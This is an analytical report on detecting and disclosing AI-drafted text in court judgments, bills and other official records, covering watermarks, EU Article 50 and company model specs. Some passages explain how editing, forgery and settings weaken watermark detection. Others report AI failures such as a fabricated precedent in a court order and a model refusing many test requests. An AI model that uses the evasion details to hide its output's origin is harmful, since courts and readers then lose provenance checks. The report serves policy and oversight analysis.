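Editing Claude's text weakens the watermark. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove it completely and that replacing every word will, but gives no figures for edits in between. OpenAI has published figures for its own watermark, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector catches about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, and 17% after a quarter of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

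These figures are for a different watermark, but they suggest that detectors will find careless users more easily than careful ones. Pasting in a draft unchanged leaves the mark intact, but a judge who rewrites most sentences to make sure they express her own view may erase it without meaning to.

### Why a miss proves little

AI may have written a text even if the detector finds no watermark. The text may be too short or too formulaic for detection, or someone may have edited it heavily. It may also come from another company's AI, whose mark Anthropic's key can't detect, or from a Claude model that did not yet have the watermark.

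Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now support text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The marks also appear when people use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so many legal products built on Claude should produce marked text. But for six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are. A company that wants its legal software to give consistent answers might well lower the temperature.

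The table doesn't give the date each model's watermark began, which matters when testing an older record. Desyatirikov (2026) noted in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 were still listed as unmarked on 23 September 2026 but as marked by 8 November. If a clerk used Sonnet 5 for an order in early September, the detector would find nothing, even though the model is on the list today.

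### How often human writing might test positive

Etzioni wrote that the watermark replaces hunches with "a statistical test with a computable error rate". That is true in theory, but Anthropic had not published a false positive rate when he wrote in August. In September, Nemecek and colleagues reported that no company had published how it calibrates its detector.

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the real rate of wrongly flagged human writing could be much higher than the theoretical one. One reason is that many guarantees are averages over all possible keys, whereas a company generally uses one key for everything. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human writing, and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company using the tenth key would wrongly flag 10% of human-written texts.

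The detector's false positive rate would make a big difference in court. Suppose 100 of 1,000 filings were written with Claude, and the detector caught 89 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag nine of the other 900 filings, so about 9% of the flagged filings would be false positives. With the bad key, it would flag 90 of those 900, a rate of 10%, and about half of the flagged filings would be false positives.

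Dao and colleagues found smaller differences between keys in their reconstruction of textGrain. Its average false-positive rate was close to the intended 1%, but a few keys exceeded 2% on some collections of text. They found a more serious problem with the detector that they believe Google uses for SynthID-Text. That detector learns from examples rather than simply averaging the scores, and its operators have to set the cutoff by running it on a sample of unmarked text. A cutoff set on ordinary web pages worked well on other web pages, but on unmarked Python code the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples.

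Judgments are not much like Python code, and Anthropic's detector may work differently, since Anthropic has not published its details. But a cutoff that suits web pages may not suit statutes and court orders, which repeat the same phrases far more often. Before a court relies on a positive result, someone should run the detector on thousands of legal documents written before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy used 800 older complaints to check Pangram this way.

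Dao and colleagues recommend a safer, much stricter cutoff. A detector with a target of 1% would flag a text only if its theoretical probability of arising by chance were at most 0.0025%. This works for the simple averaged score but not for the detector that learns from examples. With the averaged score, the stricter cutoff reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 97.8% to 93.4% of marked passages, though the loss is larger on short ones. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another watermark, also rejects the learned detector for legal or regulatory use, because a false positive could mean a wrongful accusation. Courts should probably accept the lower detection rate, because a missed AI draft leaves them no worse off than they are now, while a false positive could damage the reputation of someone who wrote the text without AI.

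Forgery is another possible cause of false positives. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that outsiders could imitate some watermarks well enough to make unmarked text test positive, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. They did not test Claude's watermark. Still, a lawyer whose brief tested positive should be able to argue that someone had tampered with it, and drafts saved while she was writing would be good evidence.

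### Who can use the detector

Most people can't check a text for Claude's mark, as *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* explained in November (Stellman, 2026). Companies have a reason to restrict their detectors, because unlimited testing would make it easier to forge the mark or evade detection.

Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview, and organisations have to apply for access. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, according to its help page. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also use the detector. Anthropic plans to expand access.

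Courts and legislatures are not on the list, but they may still qualify because Anthropic introduces it with "such as". An appeal court could apply, but the page does not guarantee that it would get access, or get it before it had to decide a case. Agencies that write regulations have a better chance if Anthropic counts them as regulators.

The list could also create an imbalance in criminal cases. Police are eligible as law enforcement, and prosecutors may be too, so they could test a defence lawyer's brief or a defendant's letter to the judge. Defence lawyers are not mentioned, so they might have no way to test a police report or repeat the prosecution's test. If a court admits a hit as evidence, the other side should be able to run the same test and see the score, not just a yes or no.

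Outsiders have had trouble confirming even that the mark exists, because they don't have access to the detector. Desyatirikov repeatedly asked Claude models to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark is present, the digits just before the choice should shift the model's preferences in a consistent way. His first ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

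A redesigned version found a clear shift in Fable 5.1 and none in two models that were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more often than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. After Anthropic added the two other models to its list, one of them showed a shift of the same size without refusing any requests. This is fairly good evidence that he was detecting the watermark, though his method can't show whether Claude wrote a particular document.

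### Content Credentials

When Claude creates a file of a supported type, it also attaches a Content Credential, a record that Claude made or processed the file. Anyone can read the credential with Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker or other software that supports the C2PA standard. Like the watermark, the credential doesn't identify the user.

Like other metadata, the credential stays with the file, so text that a clerk pastes elsewhere doesn't carry it. Converting or re-saving the file can also remove it, and a screenshot doesn't include it. These are ordinary things to do with a document, and according to UNU's article, they can destroy the information even when no one is trying to hide it.

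Anthropic mentions only image formats, such as PNG, JPG and SVG. A Content Credential might therefore help a court that receives a crash diagram as an exhibit, provided nobody has converted the file. It is unlikely to help with the text of a judgment.

### Other companies' text

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, long before the EU required it. Search Engine Journal reports that the watermark covers the Gemini app and website. The Transportation Department plans to draft rules with Gemini, but those drafts would carry a detectable watermark only if the version it uses adds one too. The AI assistant Richeri used in Esquel has never been identified. If it was the Gemini app, Google might still be able to find the watermark in point IV.

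OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues list two of its reasons. Even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale, and the burden would fall unevenly on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to write. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting developers opt in to a watermark called textGrain for text from its API, and announced a rollout to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID-Text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

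In early December 2026, the position was roughly this:

| Company | Which text carries a mark | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from the listed Claude models, worldwide | Organisations that Anthropic approves |
| Google | Output from the Gemini app and website | No public tool for text |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, as the rollout proceeds, and output from developers who opt in | Researchers first |
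| Meta and Microsoft | No text-marking policy found as of mid-August | No public tool for text |
| xAI | None from its Grok model, according to Etzioni | Nothing to test |

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* confirms that researchers get access to its detector first. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and used to work at OpenAI, told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

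Many of the known cases involve ChatGPT, including those in Porto Alegre and New Jersey. Neither place is in the EU, so ordinary ChatGPT users there would still get unmarked text under OpenAI's announced rollout. Anyone can also run an open model without a watermark on their own computer.

Each detector recognises only its own company's mark. A court checking whether a sealed filing was written with AI help would have to ask Anthropic, Google and OpenAI separately, and might have to send each company the confidential text. If all three tests came back negative, the author could still have used Grok, an open model or an American ChatGPT account.

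## The European Union's marking and labelling duties

Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text to comply with Article 50 of the 2024 AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must put a machine-readable mark in the text their systems generate. Deployers, the people or bodies that use these systems professionally, must add a label that people can read, but only to some published texts, and not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for publishing it. Officials normally approve what they publish, so many AI-drafted records in Europe will probably carry an invisible mark but no label.

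### The two duties and their exceptions

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain three exceptions:

- The system only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar.
- The system does not substantially change the user's text or its meaning.
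- A law authorises the system for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

Under the guidelines, rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning need a mark, and so do summaries. Spelling corrections and AI translations are exempt, though Claude marks translations anyway.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Crime-fighting uses authorised by law are exempt. The exception that matters most for official records applies only if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds "editorial responsibility for the publication of the content" (quoted in Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

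The European Commission defines human review as someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examining the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A grammar check, a review by another AI system or "cursory editorial approval" is not enough. If someone has AI make substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

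A signature alone therefore doesn't remove the duty to label. It can show who is responsible, but somebody must also have read the text properly. Courts and legislatures usually require less than this to adopt a text. A judge's order, for example, takes effect whether or not the judge has read it.

### Four documents, with and without review

Whether a public body must label a text depends on four questions:

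1. Did a deployer use AI to generate or manipulate it?
2. Is it published, meaning open to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers?
3. Does it aim to inform the public about a matter of public interest?
4. Did someone review its substance, and does someone hold editorial responsibility for it?

If the first three answers are yes and the last is no, the text needs a label, unless the crime exception applies.

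| Document | Label if nobody reviewed it? | Label after a proper review? | Do the guidelines settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment on a court's website | Probably | No | No |
| Bill on a parliament's website | Probably for the explanation, less clearly for the clauses | No | No |
| Ministry's press release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consultant's report that the government keeps private | No | No | Mostly |
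| The same report after the ministry publishes it | Perhaps, but it is unclear who must add it | No | No |

A court that posts its judgments online publishes them, and the guidelines list the administration of justice among matters of public interest. Online publication probably also aims to inform the public, because the parties receive their own copies. A court could argue that informing the public is only a side effect, since a judge writes mainly to decide a dispute, and the guidelines give no example involving a judgment. A judgment that goes only to the parties is not published, so the people it affects most would have no right to a label under Article 50.

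A court doesn't need to label an AI draft if the judge checks its facts and reasoning and the court takes responsibility for publishing it. This exception doesn't apply if the judge signs the draft unread, nor would it apply to a European equivalent of Wingate's restraining order, which, by his account, his chambers posted without the usual review. However, a court that publishes a draft by mistake doesn't know that it needs a label.

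It may also be unclear who the deployer is. Employees who use AI under their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, but judges are independent and don't take instructions on how to write a ruling. The European Commission describes the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system. If an intern used ChatGPT against a court's policy, as happened in Judge Neals's chambers, the court could say that it had not decided to use it.

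A bill's justification fits the wording of Article 50(4) better than its clauses do, because the clauses are proposed law while the justification is written to persuade people. The list of public-interest topics includes politics and democratic processes, but again there is no example of a bill.

If Rosário had been a councillor in an EU city and the council had published his bill online as soon as he filed it, the bill would probably have needed a label. Nobody had yet noticed that its justification stopped mid-sentence, so it could hardly have passed a human review. The lawyers and committees who examined it later might have satisfied the exception for human review, although they kept to legal questions. Article 50 would have addressed Rosário's carelessness, but not his colleagues' complaint that he hadn't told them about ChatGPT. If he had checked every provision before filing, he would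 have owed no label, and they could still have voted without knowing he had used it.

A press release is the easiest of the four cases, because a ministry issues it to inform the public. The guidelines give two similar examples. A weather service must label an AI-generated storm warning on social media unless a person has reviewed it. A civil protection agency need not label an AI-generated safety warning if an official approved it before release and the agency is responsible for it. A press officer who checks the facts in an AI draft can therefore publish it unlabelled under the ministry's name. If the officer then asks a chatbot to make the style livelier, a person must review the new version too.

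The guidelines say that a consultant doesn't need to label AI-manipulated advice to a client about complying with the law. A confidential report to a ministry is similar. If the ministry later posts the report on its website, the text is published, but the labelling duty falls on the deployer, and the ministry may not be one. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is someone who only passes on content that others made. The consultant used the AI but may not have known that the report would become public. A contract could solve this by requiring the consultant either to review the text or to label it.

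The provider's duty to mark the text is the same in all these cases, because labelling is an additional duty. A judge who reviews and signs a long AI draft can publish it without a label, and the watermark will still be there unless editing has removed it. A watermark in an unlabelled judgment is therefore no evidence that the court broke Article 50.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act, so a national court that disagreed with any of these examples could ask it for a ruling.

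### What the Code of Practice requires for text

Six independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Companies and public bodies can choose to sign it to show how they comply with Article 50, whose duties are mandatory whether or not they sign. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that have not signed must explain what they do instead and can expect more requests for information.

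The Code treats text in a chat window or on a web page differently from text inside a file. A chat reply can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. For a PDF or Word document, the Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions signed metadata only for image files, so Anthropic may still need to add it to documents.

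The Code's 200-token threshold for watermarks is roughly 150 words, Bontcheva explained in an interview summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The experts expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. For now it excludes many short orders, and perhaps the paragraph that Birss put in his judgment. Providers can also choose to keep a searchable log of their systems' output, which could identify passages too short for a watermark. But many courts would be unhappy to learn that a company kept copies of their drafts.

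Signatories must provide a free detector. Bontcheva and colleagues let them restrict the detector for text watermarks to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", because detection is less reliable for text than for images. Their examples of such users closely match Anthropic's list of eligible organisations, and both leave out courts and defence lawyers.

This restriction is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which the European Commission says providers must make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. A defendant who receives an AI-drafted judgment is exposed to it. The Code treats restricted access as temporary. Because the Commission has approved the Code, a provider that follows it is probably safe for now.

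Several of the Code's other requirements would help a court that did get access:

- The user can download a signed result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the tested text. A lawyer could use this to show which text was tested and when.
- The provider must delete the text straight after the test, which makes it less risky to check a confidential draft.
- By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together in some way. They could build a shared detector, or add a public signal to the text that shows which company's detector to use. A court would then no longer have to guess which company to ask.

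The Code is weaker on detection errors. Signatories must measure how often their detectors are wrong on texts of different lengths and kinds, and must show that the rates are low. But the Code sets no maximum false positive rate and doesn't require signatories to publish the figures. They must give their compliance documents to the authorities on request, which does little to help someone whose brief has been flagged as AI-generated.

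Under the Code, the main element of a deployer's label is the letters "AI", placed where readers will notice them, such as near the headline. A deployer can label just the passages that AI wrote. A deployer that relies on human review instead of a label must have a policy that names who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing text. It doesn't have to record individual reviews. This reduces paperwork, but an authority investigating an unlabelled press release might find a good policy and no evidence that anyone followed it. Keeping the prompts and replies, as Giammalva Bonfigli proposes for judges, would leave much better evidence.

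### Who has signed

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories, but they still have to mark text from any system they offer in the EU.

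Most of the deployers are private companies, many of them in marketing and media. The few public bodies include the National Bank of Romania, Barcelona's provincial council and the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts. No court of law, parliament or national ministry appears on the list. These institutions may be relying on human review, or they may not have thought about Article 50 at all.

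### Dates, fines and enforcement

The duty to label has applied to all deployers since 2 August 2026. It covers text that AI wrote earlier if the deployer published it on or after that date, but not text that was already public. The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of this grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A European record from October 2026 may therefore have no watermark even though its author used a major company's AI and the company obeyed the law.

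A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Anyone who thinks a provider or deployer has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

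No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026, which is not surprising because the labelling duty was four months old and the marking duty for older systems had applied for only a few days. Even later, an authority may be reluctant to fine a court. The Act's rules on high-risk AI systems forbid authorities to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, and a court could argue that the same principle covers how it labels its judgments.

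### Plain text in China and California

China has required labels on AI-generated text since 1 September 2025, when its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect. Companies that offer chatbots or writing tools must put a visible notice beside the text, or at the start, the end or a suitable point within it. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A company may leave out the visible notice at a user's request if its terms make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and if it keeps a record of the request for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it.

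The Chinese measures contain no exception for text that a person has reviewed, so anyone who posts an AI draft online has the same duty, however carefully they edited it. But both kinds of Chinese label are easily lost when someone copies the text into another document. A European watermark is more likely to last, though fewer people can read it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, doesn't require plain text to be marked. Large providers must put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and must offer a free tool for detecting them. Only laws about particular kinds of document, such as the state's rules on police reports and its new disclosure duty for attorneys, cover text. These laws apply to some records that Article 50(4) does not. For example, police don't normally publish an officer's report, so a European force could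 use AI to write one without labelling it. A Californian force must disclose the use of AI even if the officer has checked every word.

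## What AI developers tell their assistants about disclosure

AI companies have written documents that describe how their models should behave, and they also use these documents in training. The documents partly cover what an assistant should write when a law clerk asks for a draft order, which the EU's AI Act doesn't specify.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long example, with sample replies for dozens of situations. OpenAI has amended the October 2025 version at least once. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes new principles for users aged 13 to 17.

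The spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its "root" rules, such as the ban on helping with illegal activity. Many of its other rules are defaults that a user or a developer (here, a business building a product on the model) can change. Some defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction, but context is enough to override others, called guidelines. Most of the rules relevant to undisclosed drafting are defaults.

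### The assistant's own statements

By default, OpenAI forbids the assistant from misleading users, developers or third parties. This covers false statements and deliberate silence about something that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". But an explicit instruction can override the rule. In one example, a business tells a chatbot named Fred to hide that it is built on GPT-4, and Fred is supposed to say it isn't sure when a user asks. A company selling drafting software to courts could apparently give its assistant a similar instruction, and a clerk who wanted to record which model had written a draft would then get no useful answer.

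OpenAI adds that the model should follow such requests "without trying to police the truth", but that a business that misleads people with the output may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies. This moves part of the duty of honesty from the model to the customer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats honesty as close to an absolute rule and prohibits even white lies. The rule covers only sincere assertions, meaning statements that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice, so arguing one side of a question or writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying.

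### Words drafted for someone else to sign

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for a brief that ends with the sentence "I have checked every authority cited above." If the assistant tells her in the chat that it has checked the authorities when it hasn't, it breaks both companies' honesty rules. But in the brief, "I" means the lawyer, and the sentence will be true only if she checks the authorities before filing. When it writes the draft, the assistant can't know whether she will.

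OpenAI treats writing in a user's voice as ordinary work. In one sample, a user wants a livelier version of her introduction to a group, and the approved reply begins "Hi everyone, I'm Fiona!" The assistant isn't claiming to be Fiona, and the sample doesn't include a note telling the group that AI wrote the message. This is consistent with the law, under which a person can adopt words drafted by someone else as their own.

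A rule about the assistant's own assertions therefore determines very little about what a draft may say. It doesn't cover whether the draft may contain false information, so OpenAI has a separate rule on accuracy. The assistant should get facts right and leave out inessential details it is unsure of, unless a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth. For example, it may invent government statistics for a satirical article. A reasonable user would expect the truth in a restraining order, so a model that made up a case like *Cousins*, the fake precedent in the Mississippi order, would break the accuracy rule regardless of who signed the order.

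A judgment that doesn't disclose its AI-drafted text may contain no false sentence, and whether it misleads anyone depends on what readers assume about how judges write. Anthropic's constitution includes, among the standards of a good professional, not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one works for. That standard would rule out forging a witness statement, but it is much less clear that it rules out drafting a paragraph like the one Lord Justice Birss put in his judgment, since he agreed with every word and took responsibility for it.

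The rules give an assistant stronger grounds to refuse when the user wants a false statement about whether AI was used. For example, a lawyer whose court requires a certificate on AI use might ask the assistant to end its draft with "No generative AI was used to prepare this document." The assistant has direct evidence that this is false, because it is writing the document. OpenAI's default against misleading third parties applies, but the lawyer's explicit instruction might override it. The root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour is a better reason to refuse, assuming it covers lying to a court. In OpenAI's closest example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the assistant should decline and offer to help with an appeal instead.

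### Information the user did not ask for

Several parts of OpenAI's spec could lead the assistant to mention disclosure rules to a lawyer who asks for a shorter brief and probably isn't thinking about them. The assistant should be forthright about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", including possible side effects of its advice. When a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, it should briefly point out the conflict and then respect the user's decision. In the spec's example, a user wants a resignation letter for the next day, and the assistant first reminds him that he has been saving for a house.

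Avoiding sanctions is presumably one of a lawyer's long-term goals, so mentioning the court's AI rule would fit the guideline well. The spec doesn't give this example or specifically require a warning about disclosure. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to share relevant information by default. Both documents leave the model to infer that a disclosure rule might be relevant, which is difficult if the conversation doesn't show which court will receive the brief.

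The spec gives more detail about warnings to check the content. The assistant should express uncertainty whenever that should change what the user does, and should be especially careful when a mistake could do serious harm. On legal, medical and financial questions, it should also include a short disclaimer that says it is not a professional or recommends consulting one. This could remind a person without a lawyer to get advice, but it is less useful to a judge, who is already a professional. The disclaimer also doesn't mention telling readers that AI was used.

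These warnings belong in a conversation, and official text is often produced in ways that don't allow for one. OpenAI distinguishes between a chat with a person and output that goes straight into other software. In one pair of samples, the assistant has to make a small change to code that contains a bug. In a chat, it should make the change and point out the bug. If the developer has asked for only the modified code, it should leave the bug in place and not mention it.

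The same rule would apply to a program that inserts a model's reply directly into a police report or a court template. If the business that built the program asks for the narrative alone, a model that follows the spec will usually provide only that, so the program itself has to display any warning. Draft One, for example, shows officers an acknowledgement to sign. A user can also get a reply without a warning by asking for clean text, as Judge Richeri apparently did in Esquel.

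Two further rules limit what an assistant can do about a user who ignores a warning. It must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", so it can't report a lawyer to the court. It also should not decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intentions, though it may ask which court a brief is for if the answer would improve the brief.

### What the companies require of users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to anyone who uses its services but include no general duty to disclose AI use. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", which would cover a lawyer who lies about having used ChatGPT. The ban probably doesn't cover a lawyer who doesn't mention using it, especially in a court that doesn't ask.

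OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT agent, a version that can operate websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* forbids "misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". Ramiro Rosário deliberately kept ChatGPT's role in his water-meter bill secret, which would likely have broken this rule if he had used the agent. The rule doesn't apply to the ordinary chatbot he used.

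Google's prohibited use policy, as revised in December 2024, bans claiming, in order to deceive, that a person alone created AI-generated content. The ban targets passing off AI text as human work, but it applies only when someone makes that claim. A judge who signs an AI-drafted order adopts it, but signing probably doesn't amount to claiming sole authorship, because clerks write many orders.

The rules on human review are firmer. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include legal matters, essential government services, law enforcement and migration. "Submissions" count as actions, so a person who let an agent write and file an asylum claim that the person hadn't read would break the policy. A judge who signed an AI draft without reading it would probably break the policy too, because the judge would have contributed only a signature.

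OpenAI doesn't define human review, whereas the European Commission's guidelines require at least a check of the facts. A lawyer who skimmed an AI-written brief for tone, without looking up any cases, could argue that this counted as human review under OpenAI's policy.

The policies also forbid law enforcement use without OpenAI's review and approval. An officer who pastes rough notes into ChatGPT and asks for a report would seem to need that approval, even though California's law on AI-written police reports might not cover this method.

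OpenAI has also changed its rule on professional advice. The previous version, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The law firm saw a similar emphasis on human oversight in a revision Anthropic announced in August 2025. OpenAI's current rule covers people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. It is now clearer that the rule does not apply to a litigant without a lawyer who uses ChatGPT on her own case.

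### Where the responsibility falls

Businesses accept most of the responsibility for AI output by contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for using the output and judging its accuracy and suitability, with human review "as appropriate". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users.

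OpenAI's documents divide the work roughly as follows:

| | The assistant | The business that builds a product on it | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content | Should avoid errors and express uncertainty | Must evaluate the output | Must not use it to deceive |
| Human review of high-stakes actions | Not the assistant's task | Must not automate them without review | The same |
| Telling readers that AI was used | No specific duty | No general duty | No general duty, but must not conceal AI's role when using ChatGPT agent |

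Leaving disclosure mainly to people is reasonable, because they usually know where the document is going and the assistant doesn't, but enforcement is weak. OpenAI can suspend an account, but it sees the chat and rarely the finished record, so it usually won't know that a judge signed a draft unread. The defendant in that case can't see the chat that produced the record.

Making customers responsible for an AI's output doesn't ensure that they check it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a paper on the contracts that govern these models, notes that the consulting firm Deloitte has repeatedly used AI in large projects that contained made-up references. A firm of that size has the resources to check its references.

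### Attribution lines in software projects

Programmers have more experience than courts with labelling AI-assisted work in a permanent record. Most software projects keep their history in Git, which stores each change, or commit, with its author's name and a message explaining it. Altering an old message changes the identifiers of that commit and every later commit built on it, so projects seldom do it.

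Some coding assistants write commit messages and credit themselves in them. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has by default added a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude. Users can turn this off in the settings or delete the line before sharing the commit. As with declarations in Canada's Federal Court, the line is good evidence of AI use, but its absence is only weak evidence that no AI was used.

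A project can set its own disclosure rule, whatever the assistant does by default. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, got one after its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, discussed AI at a 2025 meeting. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers wanted a human to be accountable for every change and contributors to disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. The policy came out with Linux 7.0.

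The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* describes separate lines in the project's history for recording AI help and human responsibility for the code. Every contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The document says AI agents "MUST NOT" add this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line records that AI helped.

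In an earlier copy of the Linux kernel document, the "Assisted-by" line originally gave the tool's name and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little or no useful information. Three other developers reviewed the change in July, and some versions of the project's documentation now have the shorter line.

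Brauner is probably right that a model's name rarely helps someone review one change. But if developers later discovered that a particular model kept making the same dangerous mistake, the name would have let them search the history for that model's changes. With the shorter line, they can find AI-assisted changes but can't tell which model was used.

The kernel document also gives instructions to the AI tools themselves. An assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix. If it couldn't do one of these, it must "say so explicitly", because maintainers waste time on unverified reports. It must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

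The instruction to report what was not tested is more useful to a reviewer than the "Assisted-by" line because it identifies the work that remains. For a court order, the assistant could similarly note that it had not confirmed four of the citations or seen the witness statements. In Mississippi, such a note to Judge Wingate's clerk would have pointed to some of the worst errors, if the clerk had read it and the model had correctly identified what it hadn't checked.

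AI use is easier to label in software than in court judgments. A commit message is separate from the code, so adding a line to it can't change what the program does. A judgment has no separate place for a label, though a court's docket entry comes close. Judges also have to persuade the losing party that they thought about the case, while programmers mostly need the code to work and can run it to find out.

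### Whether assistants follow these instructions

A behaviour document states how a company wants its assistant to behave, but the assistant may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The cases in official records seldom include the whole conversation, so they rarely show whether the assistant behaved as intended. The surviving line from Richeri's chat contains no warning, but the assistant may have given one in a sentence that he deleted.

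A good test would request the same court order from several assistants with different amounts of context. In one request, the testers might ask only for a summary of the law, as Birss did. In another, they would identify the user as a judge's clerk and name the court. They would count warnings to check the content separately from warnings about disclosure, since an assistant could be good at giving one and never give the other. They would also need to include requests from students and novelists, to see how often the assistants warned people who had no reason to care. Finally, they would repeat the requests with an instruction to return only the text of the order. If the warnings disappeared, the companies that build drafting tools for courts and police would need to add their own.

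## Whether an assistant should stay silent, flag, annotate or refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic largely leave their assistants to decide how to handle a draft that may end up in an official record. An assistant can hand over the text without mentioning disclosure or checking. It can flag the issue to the user outside the draft, or annotate the draft with a visible statement of AI involvement. It can also refuse the whole request or just the part that causes the problem.

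Few people have written about this exact choice, but American lawyers argued for decades about a similar one. Some people who represent themselves in court pay a lawyer to draft their papers, and the court never learns that a lawyer helped. Bar associations disagreed about whether lawyers could ghostwrite these papers, and many of their arguments also apply to AI.

### The case for silence

1. Whoever signs a document takes responsibility for it, regardless of who drafted it.
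2. Leaving out the drafter's role deceives nobody, unless a rule requires disclosure or the document denies that anyone helped.
3. If neither exception applies, the signer is entitled to decide whether to mention the help.
4. So the assistant should write the draft and say nothing more.

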